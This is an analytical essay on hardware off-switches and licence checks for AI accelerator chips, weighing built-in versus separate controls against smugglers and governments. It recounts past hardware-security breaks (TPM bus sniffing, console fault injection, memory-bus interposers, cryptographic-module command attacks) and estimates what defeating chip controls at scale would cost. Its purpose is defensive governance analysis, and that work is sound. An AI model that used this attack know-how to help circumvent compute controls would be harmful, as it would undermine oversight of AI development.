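Petrie's off-switch is also meant to become effective at 10,000 chips. A secret project of that size could split its chips between four buildings, each using about 2.5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could let groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. Inspectors might therefore have to find and monitor quite small data centres.

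A dead man's switch stops a smuggled chip if the smuggler can't get licences for it, even if nobody knows where the chip is. This is the strongest reason to have a shutdown control in the hardware, and software halts and power cuts can't do the same. But the switch can't stop chips that have already been smuggled, because they don't have one.

A government that openly breaks an agreement can send the inspectors home and keep powering its data centres without hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude questions of sovereignty from their analysis, so their confidence in cutting the power assumes that the government still allows it. If it doesn't, other countries can bargain, threaten or attack, but they can't turn off the machines from outside. If the chips needed licences to run, other countries could withhold them, and the chips would stop within a licence period unless the government had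 already learned to bypass the licence check.

Both of these cases involve a minority of chips, while a universal switch would put every honest owner at some risk. One compromise is to require the switch only on exports to places where smuggling is likely and inspectors can't go. But the smuggler CNAS describes passed for a legitimate customer in Malaysia. If chips bought through apparently safe customers came without the switch, smugglers would look for more such customers.

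## How separate and built-in security parts fared in earlier devices

No commercial AI chip is known to have a shutdown control, so there are no known attacks on one to study. The nearest evidence comes from security parts in bank equipment, PCs, games consoles and pay-TV cards. Manufacturers put some of these parts in separate chips and built others into the main processor, and attackers had good reasons to attack both kinds.

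Pay-TV cards have used both separate and built-in security parts. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, describes an early version with a separate cryptographic chip inside the card. This chip worked out the key for the current programme whether or not the subscriber had paid, and passed it to the card's processor, which released it only to paying subscribers. Pirates got the key by tapping the wire between the two chips. The next version put the cryptographic circuit inside the processor, so pirates had to reconstruct the circuit from microscope images. By the late 1990s, some were paying commercial laboratories to do this.

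Building the security circuit into the chip made the first successful attack much more expensive but did little to limit the damage that followed. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so a pirate who extracted it could sell hundreds of thousands of counterfeits.

### Trusted platform modules

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that stores a PC's keys and records which software the PC started with. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can have the TPM release the disk's key only if the PC started with the expected software. A thief who starts a stolen laptop with other software can't read the disk. The first TPMs were separate chips on the motherboard, so they had to send the key to the processor across the board.

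In February 2024 a hardware hacker known as Stacksmashing read the BitLocker encryption key off the board of a ten-year-old Lenovo laptop in under a minute. According to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico*, the attack worked because the traffic between the separate security chip and the processor was unencrypted. Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 seconds* (2024) notes that a thief would also have to take the drive or spend time copying it. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* reports the same weakness in a 2023 model, so the first laptop's age wasn't the problem. Each laptop has its own key, so a thief has to repeat the attack on each one, but that isn't much of an obstacle when the equipment costs under $10.

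Stacksmashing never broke into the TPM itself. It released the key to the right software, as its designers intended, and he listened.

Intel and AMD now offer TPMs that run as firmware on a security processor inside the CPU. PC makers liked them because they were convenient and saved the cost of an extra chip, and Windows 11 later required a TPM. Building the TPM into the CPU also removed the exposed wires that connected the two.

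Attackers turned to the security processor instead. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how researchers used voltage faults to make AMD's security processor accept firmware that AMD hadn't signed. Others used the same method against the TPM in AMD's consumer processors. Their equipment cost under $200, and with practice they needed two to three hours for each new machine. That is far slower than 43 seconds, but they extracted everything the TPM protected, whereas someone who taps a separate TPM gets only the keys it sends while they are listening.

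The difference matters most when the owner sets BitLocker to require a PIN as well, because the TPM then limits how often anyone can guess it. After 32 wrong guesses, Windows allows one guess every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 69 days. An attacker who has only tapped the wires of a separate TPM still faces that limit, but one who has extracted the secrets of a firmware TPM can make the guesses on another computer and finish in seconds. The separate chip therefore did better at limiting guesses, which is closer to a shutdown control's job than storing a key is.

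Shen and Qin also broke AMD's security processor without physical tampering. They attacked EPYC Milan, a generation of server CPUs, starting with full control of the server's software and stored firmware. A flaw in the start-up code let them run their own firmware on the security processor. AMD had protected the fuses holding the chip's root secret against reading but not against writing, and write access was enough to work out the secret. They could then forge reports that the chip was running any firmware version. Each chip has its own secret, so an attacker has to repeat the work on each one, but the attack needs only software and the code is public.

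Petrie's firmware licensing would also depend on the chip's start-up code and fuses. Nvidia may well have avoided AMD's mistakes, but a clean record so far is weak evidence that a chip's fuses are safe, because AMD's Milan had been on sale for about five years before anyone published the problem with its fuses.

### Games consoles

Much like a chip smuggler, a game console's owner has the machine at home, has plenty of time, and wants to run things the manufacturer hasn't approved.

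Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, sent its start-up secrets, including a key, across the circuit board from a support chip to the processor. Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, tapped that connection and read the key. Other Xboxes used the same key, so his work on one console helped people who wanted to unlock theirs.

Sony's PlayStation 2, from 2000, also passed security messages between its graphics chip and small chips in approved accessories. But each exchange began with a new random challenge, so attackers couldn't reuse recorded answers. Anderson reports that makers of unlicensed accessories needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up. A connection that attackers can reach is therefore much less of a weakness if they can't reuse what they find on it. Petrie's nonces likewise prevent attackers from reusing old licences.

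Microsoft put the start-up code and keys of its next two consoles on the main chip, and attackers responded with fault injection. TechSpot describes the Reset Glitch Hack, which defeated the Xbox 360 by using a brief pulse on the processor's reset line to make a security check go wrong. Hobbyists soon sold small circuit boards that produced the pulse automatically, so the attack spread well beyond the people who understood it.

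The Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted attack for over 12 years, until security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a break at a conference in 2026. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) mentions a 2019 presentation in which Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, explained how his team had protected the console. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the reset line could no longer be used to break in, so Gaasedelen used two precise voltage faults in quick succession. He couldn't see what the chip was doing, so he developed new tools to find out. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* estimates that finding the right moments for the faults took roughly 100,000 to several million restarts.

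Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update, because the start-up code is part of the silicon. But the attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

Twelve years would be long enough for an AI chip, and Petrie's estimates assume only five. However, a console costs a few hundred dollars, so few people can justify years of work to unlock one, while a group with thousands of idle accelerators could pay a whole team to do it. On the Xbox 360, a fault attack became cheap after someone packaged it, and the same could happen to the price of unlocking a whole fleet of AI chips.

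### The IBM 4758

TPMs and the first Xbox's support chip had no enclosure, but the IBM 4758, another separate part, had one of the best on the market. It was the leading commercial cryptographic module of the early 2000s, and banks used such modules to handle customers' PINs. Inside the enclosure, a sheet with four overlapping conductive patterns surrounded a metal shield, and cutting into the sheet risked setting off an alarm that erased the keys. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the top FIPS 140 rating.

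Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and his students broke into the 4758 through the commands it accepted from the bank's own computer, but they never found a way through its hardware. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the bank's computer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of commands, without needing a laboratory. The flaws were in the banking application that most customers used, so they affected every module that ran it. Anderson says that most competing products were worse.

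The level 4 certificate was no protection, because it covered only the hardware. The 4758 also had a formally verified operating system, but that didn't protect against flaws in the application running on it. Many of those flaws came from older devices that the 4758 had to stay compatible with. Visa also required new operations from time to time, which introduced new weaknesses in all the banks' modules.

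That history is fairly encouraging for a separate control that only checks licences. It would accept only one kind of message, so reviewers could examine every way of abusing it. A guarantee processor that also installs new rules, counts training operations and exchanges keys with other processors would have many more commands that its designers could get wrong.

Cheaper modules had worse enclosures. Anderson writes that a Swiss army knife can sometimes defeat a device rated at level 3, one level below the 4758. A maintenance engineer could also disable an early module's sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Alarms also destroyed modules that nobody had attacked. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, cold enough to trigger some temperature alarms, and some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay arrived dead.

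### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Confidential computing has to hide a customer's data from the cloud company. The processor encrypts the data it writes to memory, keeps the key on its die, and signs reports showing the customer what is running. But a server has far too much memory to fit on the processor's die, so the memory sits in modules that plug into the board, and the encrypted data has to cross connections that anyone who opens the server can reach.

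In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks on these connections. Each attack used an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which only reads memory traffic. Because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, the researchers could compile a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their contents (Intel, 2025). Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, both reads the traffic and interferes with it. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one to read or change data that should be accessible only through the other. According to KU Leuven, the hardware costs less than 50 euros, and a maintenance worker with access to the board could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

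Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended WireTap to DDR5, the type in current servers. They built their equipment for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in an article quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, to 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, but an owner already does.

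TEE.fail had wider effects than most physical attacks because opening one server was enough to make other computers pass as protected. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, which let them sign false reports on any computer.

The manufacturers had accepted this weakness in exchange for capacity. An earlier version of Intel's technology, for PCs, varied the encryption with every write and so resisted such attacks, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version can protect up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. A setting on its newer chips gives some extra protection against Battering RAM, but Intel still regards physical attacks like TEE.fail as outside what its technology is meant to stop. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising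 Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations.

Little had changed by September 2026. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) still names TEE.fail and Battering RAM as the practical attacks and thinks it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Sakurai instead proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for its processor, to show customers that the server is in a guarded building. This makes sense if customers trust the organisation, but it would not help a shutdown control that has to work against the chip's owner, because the owner employs the guards.

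AI accelerators avoid part of the problem because their memory is inside the package. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, note that attackers can't tap or tamper with a memory bus in the package as they can with one on a board. Some security analyses therefore treat this memory as being as trustworthy as the die. Other signals still leave the package. In confidential mode, Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt both the PCIe link to the CPU and the NVLink connections between accelerators, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

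The quality of that encryption matters, as the Intel and AMD servers show. Petrie and Aarne assume AES-GCM in their cost estimates for an interlock. It uses a new number for each message, so identical data looks different every time and an eavesdropper can't learn to recognize repeated messages. AES-GCM also detects tampering, which the servers' memory encryption did not reliably do. A designer who used weaker encryption to reduce the overhead would make the same trade-off as Intel.

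Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's checks without breaking an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer and ran their own work without protection. The flaw was in how the software linked the CPU's report to the accelerator's. The same trick could fool a regulator who asks for proof that a chip has installed licensing firmware, unless the proof is tied to that particular chip.

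### Keeping a secret and blocking use

In pay-TV cards, PCs and consoles, moving the security function onto the main chip ended the cheapest kind of eavesdropping. Attackers then had to use fault injection, find flaws in the start-up code, or reconstruct the circuit in a laboratory. This favours building a shutdown control into the AI chip itself, but the comparison is imperfect. Most of the older parts held a secret that an attacker needed to see only once, while Petrie's main design holds no secret.

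An attacker wants a chip with a shutdown control to keep working without permission, so a separate control is more vulnerable than a separate TPM. A thief who removes the TPM from a laptop loses the disk's key with it. Removing a retrofitted control gives a smuggler a working accelerator, unless the control's enclosure disables the accelerator first.

A few older devices did have to block use. Some early pay-TV systems gave each customer a card that opened every channel, then broadcast messages to cancel the channels the customer hadn't paid for. Pirates put a device between the card and the decoder that discarded these messages. The card itself worked correctly, but like any control that depends on receiving an "off" command, it could be defeated by blocking that command.

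Some payphone cards kept a count of the remaining units but relied on the phone to supply the extra voltage needed to change it. Owners stopped the count from falling by putting sticky tape over the contact that carried this voltage. Manufacturers then generated the voltage inside the chip, but an attacker with a laser could still destroy that circuit. Petrie is therefore right to worry about the voltage source for his antifuse counters.

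Apple's iPhone 5c locked after ten wrong PINs. Its encryption key was built into the main chip, but a separate memory chip recorded the guesses. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov showed that he could copy this memory and restore the old contents after every few guesses, so the phone never reached its limit. Petrie's firmware design keeps its record of used licences in secure memory to prevent the same kind of attack.

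None of these devices repeated the check thousands of times across the die, which is Petrie's central idea. The consoles and AMD's processors depended on one chain of start-up checks, so a single well-placed failure let an attacker's code control everything that followed. Petrie's blocks run no firmware that an attacker could replace, and each repeatedly checks for new licences. There is good reason to expect them to resist fault injection better, but the older devices don't show whether they would. The 4758 is also only a partial guide to sealed accelerators, because its enclosure surrounded the whole computer it protected and that computer produced very little heat.

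## What it would cost to defeat a switch on thousands of chips

A well-equipped laboratory could probably unlock one AI chip eventually, whether its shutdown control is built in or separate, but one chip is of little use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of developers using more than 100,000 H100s to train their most advanced models. Petrie designed his off-switch to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. An attacker therefore needs a method that works on thousands of chips and leaves them able to run for weeks.

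The attacker pays part of the cost once, and the rest rises with the number of chips:

total cost = research + (number of chips × cost per chip)

If $50 million of research produces a program that switches off the licence check, the research costs $5,000 per chip across 10,000 chips, or $500 per chip across 100,000. If it instead produces a procedure that a technician must carry out on each chip with a laboratory machine, the last chip costs about as much to unlock as the first. This is why Rohlf wants a control to make the attacker's costs rise with every chip.

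### The argument about editing finished chips

The most direct way to defeat a built-in control is to rewire the die with a focused ion beam. Several users of the forum LessWrong debated whether anyone could do this in bulk, and *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies* collects most of the exchange.

Cale doubted that an enclosure could reliably stop someone from separating a licence-checking part from its accelerator, so he suggested putting both on one die. Engineers, including one who had built chips at Apple and another from Intel, had told him that even a state might find it hard to change a chip's logic without breaking it. This struck him because engineers rarely call anything secure.

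A user called robo had already proposed a design close to Petrie's, with "toll units" in dozens to thousands of places on the die. robo objected that a separate checker has to send the accelerator a signal meaning "you may run". An attacker could record and replay that signal unless something inside the accelerator could detect the repeat.

Vladimir Nesov, another user, argued that a control spread across the die would be safe from bulk editing. A modern chip has more than 15 layers of metal wiring above its transistors, and the attacker would have to change many fine connections deep in that stack without damaging the layers above. Nesov expected this to be "completely infeasible" for 10,000 chips, but said he was reasoning from general principle and did not know specifically how such editing works.

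He also thought that self-destruct mechanisms matter little at this scale, because an attacker can practise on a few chips and change the method after each failure. This is a serious objection to enclosures that destroy the chip, since someone who wants 10,000 accelerators can accept losing 50 while learning how to open the rest.

A hardware-security practitioner, jonathan h, replied that an edit would probably cost less than $1,000. He estimated that renting a focused ion beam costs $100 to $350 an hour and that one modification takes under an hour on the machine, plus about a day of preparation away from it. He took the preparation time from a study of a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, a far simpler chip than an H100. Cale, who had asked the AI model Claude about the study, pointed out that it involved reading data from the chip's memory, not changing its circuits. jonathan h agreed but stood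 by his estimate because edits use the same machine.

He has a commercial interest in the answer, because the enclosures from TamperSec, whose jobs he advertised, look more necessary if such edits are cheap, and that is a reason to want to see his calculations. By May 2025 he had said that a project he was mentoring would release more accurate costs in two to three months, and that a paper on the possible attacks would appear in about the same time. Neither is known to have appeared by December 2026. The $1,000 figure is therefore a guess by someone who knows the equipment, and no published test on an advanced accelerator supports it.

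### Small features and the back of the die

The most common chip-editing tools use a beam of gallium ions. Petrie claims that these tools cannot resolve the features of chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. According to jonathan h, gallium tools can make edits as small as about 7 nanometres, and helium tools, which cost three to five times as much, can reach 1 or 2 nanometres.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the "5 nm" or "3 nm" in a process's name is a marketing label and doesn't measure anything on the chip. The H100's smallest features are 9 to 12 nanometres according to jonathan h, who got the figure from Claude. If that is roughly right, a gallium tool can just about resolve them, and Petrie's argument from size is weaker than it seems.

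TSMC makes the H100 on 4N, a version of its 5 nm process customised for Nvidia. In the thread, jonathan h mistakenly places the chip on TSMC's 3 nm process. The wires on a 5 nm chip are somewhat further apart than the 24 nanometres he quotes, so his mistake makes editing look slightly harder than it is.

Even a beam that can resolve a feature may not be able to edit it safely, because it also damages the material around its target. As circuits shrink, more of them fall within the damaged zone. Petrie cites a study of the limits of focused ion beams on 14 nm chips, which have larger features than the H100. Any trouble the tools have with those chips is probably worse on newer ones.

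jonathan h would avoid Nesov's 15 layers of wiring by working from the back of the silicon, where he says almost no current chip has any protection. That is a good answer to Nesov, but in Petrie's design the licence checks and the circuits they control are close neighbours from either side. Petrie would also duplicate parts inside each block, such as the counter, so that a single edit wouldn't be enough.

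The back of the die may not stay exposed, because chipmakers are starting to move power wiring there. jonathan h expected this to make attacks from that side harder within two to six years. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that focused ion beams and the microscopes used to image chips are getting cheaper. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns* says an attack that once cost $5,000 now costs $100 or $200, though he was discussing physical attacks in general.

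### A billion dollars against 10,000 chips

If Petrie's billion-dollar adversary already has 10,000 locked chips and spends all its money on unlocking them, it has $100,000 for each chip. jonathan h's figures then give a rough idea of what it could afford. The calculation below assumes that:

- each edit takes one hour and defeats one block;
- the machine costs $100 to $350 an hour;
- no edit ever fails;
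- the attacker has to defeat just over half the blocks, which is Petrie's own description of the task.

| Control on the die | Edits per chip | Machine cost per chip | Machine cost for 10,000 chips | Machine time for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | $100–350 | $1–3.5 million | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 blocks | 501 | $50,000–175,000 | $0.5–1.75 billion | 570 years |
| 10,000 blocks | 5,001 | $0.5–1.75 million | $5–17.5 billion | 5,700 years |

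A single check offers almost no protection against this attacker, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Even at the full $1,000 per chip, including preparation, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 1% of the budget, and two machines running day and night would finish in about seven months. Unlocking 100,000 in the same time would take 10% of the budget and 20 machines.

With 10,000 blocks, the attacker would need between 5 and 17.5 times as much money as it has. A thousand blocks would take up less space on the die, but the attacker could afford to defeat them at the lower hourly rate.

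A factor of five isn't a comfortable margin. The attacker can spend about $20 on each of the 5,001 edits, which buys 12 minutes on the cheapest machine. If all the blocks had the same layout, an engineer could program the machine once to repeat the edit across the die, perhaps much faster than one an hour. Petrie suggests producing several physical layouts from the same circuit design. That would force the attacker to prepare more kinds of edit, though each could still be reused on every chip.

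The machine time is a bigger obstacle than the money. To finish 10,000 chips in a year, the project would need about 5,700 machines running continuously, or more than 1,100 if each edit took only 12 minutes. A secret project would struggle to buy that many specialised machines and hire operators without attracting attention. A government could find $5 billion more easily, but it would need just as many machines.

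The assumption that no edit fails strongly favors the attacker. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, a chip's chance of surviving 5,001 edits is 0.999^5001, or about 1 in 150. At 99.99% reliability, about 61% of chips would survive. These figures assume that any damage ruins the whole chip. An attacker might be able to leave a damaged core switched off and use the rest, so the real losses could be smaller. Even so, making thousands of edits per chip requires near-perfect reliability, whereas a tool that fails one time in ten is good enough if each chip needs only one edit.

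If the controls are separate parts and every accelerator has its own enclosure, an attacker with the same budget can again spend $100,000 on each. If the enclosure is a sealed rack of 72, the attacker has to open only 139 racks to get 10,000 accelerators, and can spend about $7.2 million per rack. A rack-sized enclosure would therefore have to cost 72 times as much to breach to give the same protection. Practicing on racks is also more expensive, since a failed attempt could destroy 72 accelerators at once.

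Some separate controls have a worse problem, because an attacker can defeat them without tampering with every chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers a rule that limits how many accelerators can work together. An attacker could split a training run across several permitted clusters and tamper with only the few devices that carry combined results between them. Tampering with a few devices wouldn't defeat a shutdown control that requires each accelerator to have its own permission to run.

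### When one success unlocks every chip

The table leaves out failures that all the blocks share, and adding blocks does nothing to prevent those.

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of defeating any one block, and success against one doesn't affect the chance of defeating the next. The chance of defeating all ten of ten blocks is then about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of defeating thousands is practically zero. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the designers made a mistake that opens every block. The attacker's overall chance is then about 5.1% with ten blocks and 5% with 10,000. These percentages are invented, but with any set of identical locks, the shared mistake accounts for nearly all the risk after the first few.

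A stolen signing key is the simplest failure that affects all the chips, because it unlocks every one at almost no cost. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys. To stop the adversary he assumes, each batch would have to be smaller than 10,000 chips, so a fleet of a million would need more than 100 keys. The authoriser would also have to store the keys separately, because a thief who found them all in one place could unlock the whole fleet.

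A flaw in the circuit design could also let an attacker unlock the whole fleet. Designers check circuits extensively before manufacture, but the 2026 survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* notes that flaws can still go undetected until the chips are in use. AI tools that find such flaws for designers could presumably find them for attackers too, which would lower the research cost of an attack. No update could repair a flaw in Petrie's blocks, because their logic is fixed in the silicon.

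The blocks may also depend on the same faulty part. If they all used the same random number generator design and its output turned out to be predictable, old licences might work again across the chip. Shared power or clock circuits could also let one disturbance affect many blocks. Petrie's randomly timed checks help against such disturbances, as would the detectors he suggests adding, which reset a block's allowance when they sense a fault attack.

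Ansari considers sabotage during design, packaging or manufacture the most serious threat from governments, because one hidden change can spread to an entire production run. Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart and image a sample of finished chips. A modern die's complexity protects it from editing but also makes this inspection harder, since a hidden circuit is easier to miss among billions of transistors.

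### Making the locks different

Petrie's mix of block designs is meant to keep a single mistake from unlocking the whole chip. If four block designs each had an independent 10% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance that all four had one would be 1 in 10,000.

The mistakes might well be related. The same engineers could misunderstand a requirement the same way four times, or all four kinds could rely on the same licence-handling rule. Buying designs from different companies helps only if the companies made different choices. According to an account Schneier quotes, TEE.fail, the memory-bus attack, defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers.

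Another approach is to vary the control from one chip to the next. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests building important parts of the control from reconfigurable logic, whose circuits can differ between chips. Someone who defeated one version could then attack only a fraction of the fleet. But even a quarter of a 100,000-chip fleet is 25,000 chips, more than enough for Petrie's adversary. Using different blocks on the same chip can prevent an attack from succeeding, rather than only limiting how many chips it affects.

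Replacing chips regularly also helps. The same report assumes that accelerators last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two, and that each new generation fixes the flaws found in the previous one. An attack that took four years to develop might then be ready only after most of its targets had been replaced. This works best against attackers who need the newest chips. A smuggler with 10,000 older accelerators can keep them running and has more time to find a way to defeat the switch.

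### Ansari's three designs and three adversaries

Ansari compares three ways to put usage controls into hardware: Petrie's distributed blocks, Petrie and Aarne's enclosed guarantee processor, and the performance counters that chips already have.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness | Where Ansari would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed blocks | Many independent checks | No single protective boundary | Not in the suggested combination |
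| Enclosed guarantee processor | One boundary to strengthen | Single point of failure | International verification |
| Existing performance counters | Lowest cost, since the circuits exist | Open to firmware and built for debugging | Domestic rules with cooperative companies |

An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, and measures its power use. A maker could add logic that stops the chip when one of these counts reaches a licensed limit. Ansari rates this as the weakest option against an adversary, but it may be enough for a cloud company that wants to obey the law and protect its reputation.

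Ansari prefers the enclosed processor partly because Petrie's blocks are small. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect against fault attacks and against people who measure a circuit's power use to discover its secrets. The concern about faults is reasonable, but the one about power measurements applies mainly to Petrie's alternative blocks, because his main design holds no secret.

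Ansari also says that nobody has published work on how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a guarantee processor. That is slightly overstated, since Petrie and Aarne have published encryption estimates and Wang and colleagues have tested their PCIe controller. How much performance would be lost by checking the much faster links between accelerators is still unknown.

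The comparison considers three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware, and Ansari thinks existing protections such as secure boot can handle these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could buy equipment for physical attacks, but would use it only on selected chips. Governments have laboratories that can edit circuits, probe them or reconstruct an entire design.

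Ansari argues that such attacks "do not scale" even for governments, because working on thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. jonathan h's figures support this if each chip needs 5,001 edits, but if each needs only one, editing 10,000 chips would cost less than $10 million. Ansari's argument therefore fits the distributed blocks best, although they are the one design missing from the suggested combination. A guarantee processor needs an enclosure that is expensive to open, because one or two edits might be enough once an attacker is inside.

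### Raising the price or leaving evidence

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* defines a tamper-proof device as one that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to alter. A tamper-resistant device is too expensive for some of those attackers to alter, but not all, and a tamper-evident one lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply. A chip could therefore be tamper-proof if the only relevant attacker is a $1 billion project, but only tamper-resistant if governments are also relevant attackers.

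Ansari's argument for making tampering detectable applies mainly to governments. Inspectors could detect it by examining chips or noticing discrepancies in a register of their owners. Against companies and non-state groups, the hardware should make breaking the rules cost more than following them.

Evidence of tampering is more useful when a government needs thousands of chips, because it has to hide every chip it alters. Suppose it has secretly altered 10,000 of its one million accelerators. An inspector who examines 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300. One method Ansari mentions, cutting through the die to look at its cross-section, destroys the chip, but losing 300 accelerators out of a million would be acceptable for a treaty. The sample is useful only if the government can't keep the altered chips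 away from the inspector and the inspector can recognise the change.

Nobody inspects a smuggler's chips, so the control can stop a smuggler only by being too expensive to defeat. Ansari's comparison with the cost of following the rules doesn't quite fit here, because a smuggler can't buy a valid licence at any price. The realistic alternative is to get computing power some other way, for example by buying accelerators that have no switch. Petrie's adversary could spend $100,000 per chip, which is well above the usual price of an H100. While unlocked chips remain on sale, defeating even 1,000 blocks might cost more than an attacker would pay.

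## Who can inspect the switch, who holds its keys, and what happens when it fails

A built-in control is hard to check for the same reasons it is hard to remove. Petrie would scatter his blocks among billions of transistors whose layout is a trade secret, so a foreign buyer would have to trust the maker that every block was in place and that none did anything extra. A separate guarantee processor is easier to remove, but another company can design it and publish every circuit. Petrie and Aarne hope to get some of both advantages by keeping the control in self-contained blocks on the die and publishing only those blocks.

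Outsiders could then check the licence logic, but not whether the blocks are in the right places. Petrie's design needs several blocks on every path that carries data, and to confirm that, an auditor has to see the accelerator's own layout. The maker could show it to a few auditors in confidence, but everyone else would then have to trust them.

A chip with a partly public design already exists. Andrew Huang, who extracted the key from the first Xbox, describes it in a blog post, *Baochip-1x* (bunnie studios, 2026). The company Crossbar was designing a security chip, and Huang added his own open-source processor in unused space on the die. All the circuits that compute on data are public. The closed parts include the voltage regulators and the internal bus, which Huang compares to wires because data should come out unchanged. He admits he can't rule out a back door in the closed parts.

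Publishing the design has already exposed a possible flaw. A reader of the blog who went through the code pointed out that one of Crossbar's encryption circuits uses a protection method that researchers have known to be leaky since 2005. Huang agreed that an attacker could quite possibly exploit this, and Crossbar has published a response. As Huang understands it, the certification schemes that banks and governments rely on tend to give open chips lower scores, because a published design makes flaws easier to find. A law requiring certified hardware could therefore push makers of shutdown controls to keep their designs secret.

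### Comparing finished chips with the design

Inspectors also have to check that the factory made what the designers published. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report on treaties, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur altered 1,000 chips during production, the sample would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one of them. With 10,000 altered chips, the chance would be over 99.99%. Under this proposal, inspectors might save money by fully imaging only some of the sample. If they imaged one in ten, the chance of imaging an altered chip would fall to about 10% for 1,000 altered chips and 63% for 10,000.

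The inspector also has to recognise the alteration. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied electron-microscope images of four chips made on 90 to 28 nanometre processes. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job. For all four chips, the researchers found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same in the images. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. By swapping such cells, the researchers built a back door into Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. The back door gives a program privileges it shouldn't have, and an inspector using these images wouldn't see it.

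Imaging more chips the same way wouldn't help. Designers who know about the problem in advance can avoid the lookalike cells with little effect on area or speed. But the problem was worst at 28 nanometres, the smallest process studied, and accelerators use much smaller ones. If a separate processor only checks licences, its maker can use an older process that is easier to image, while a block on the die has to use the same process as the accelerator.

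A saboteur could also alter a circuit without changing any visible shape on the chip. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon to control how each transistor behaves, and altering this doping in a few transistors can change what the circuit does. Detecting the change requires more detailed imaging. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites a cost for this imaging 16 times that of imaging a layer of metal wiring, so inspectors could afford to check only a few chips this way.

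Electron-microscope inspection usually destroys the chip, so the chips people use are not the ones inspected. Huang prefers infrared light, which passes through silicon and leaves the chip working. Infrared is too coarse to check individual cells, but bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* explains that it can reveal memory blocks that are not in the published design, because even the smallest block is easily large enough to see. Owners could use it to check every chip they buy, provided the package lets the light in.

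Comparing a finished chip with its design can't reveal a weakness that was in the design from the start, because the two would match. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the control together and justify every choice to each other. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can't prove a physical barrier correct as they sometimes can a program.

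### Reprogrammable chips and voting processors

An FPGA's circuits come from a configuration file, and if that file is public, anyone can check the licence logic. Petrie and Aarne add that the chip's regular structure makes physical irregularities easier to spot, and that different configurations can do the same job. A factory that doesn't know where the licence check will sit can't easily plant a back door in it. But the factory could tamper with the circuit that loads the configuration, so that the chip reports the published version while running another.

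If three processors from different makers vote on each decision and one has a back door, the other two outvote it. Voting would not catch a mistake in the specification, because all three processors would follow it. The circuit that counts the votes also has to be trustworthy, since anyone who controls it can set the result.

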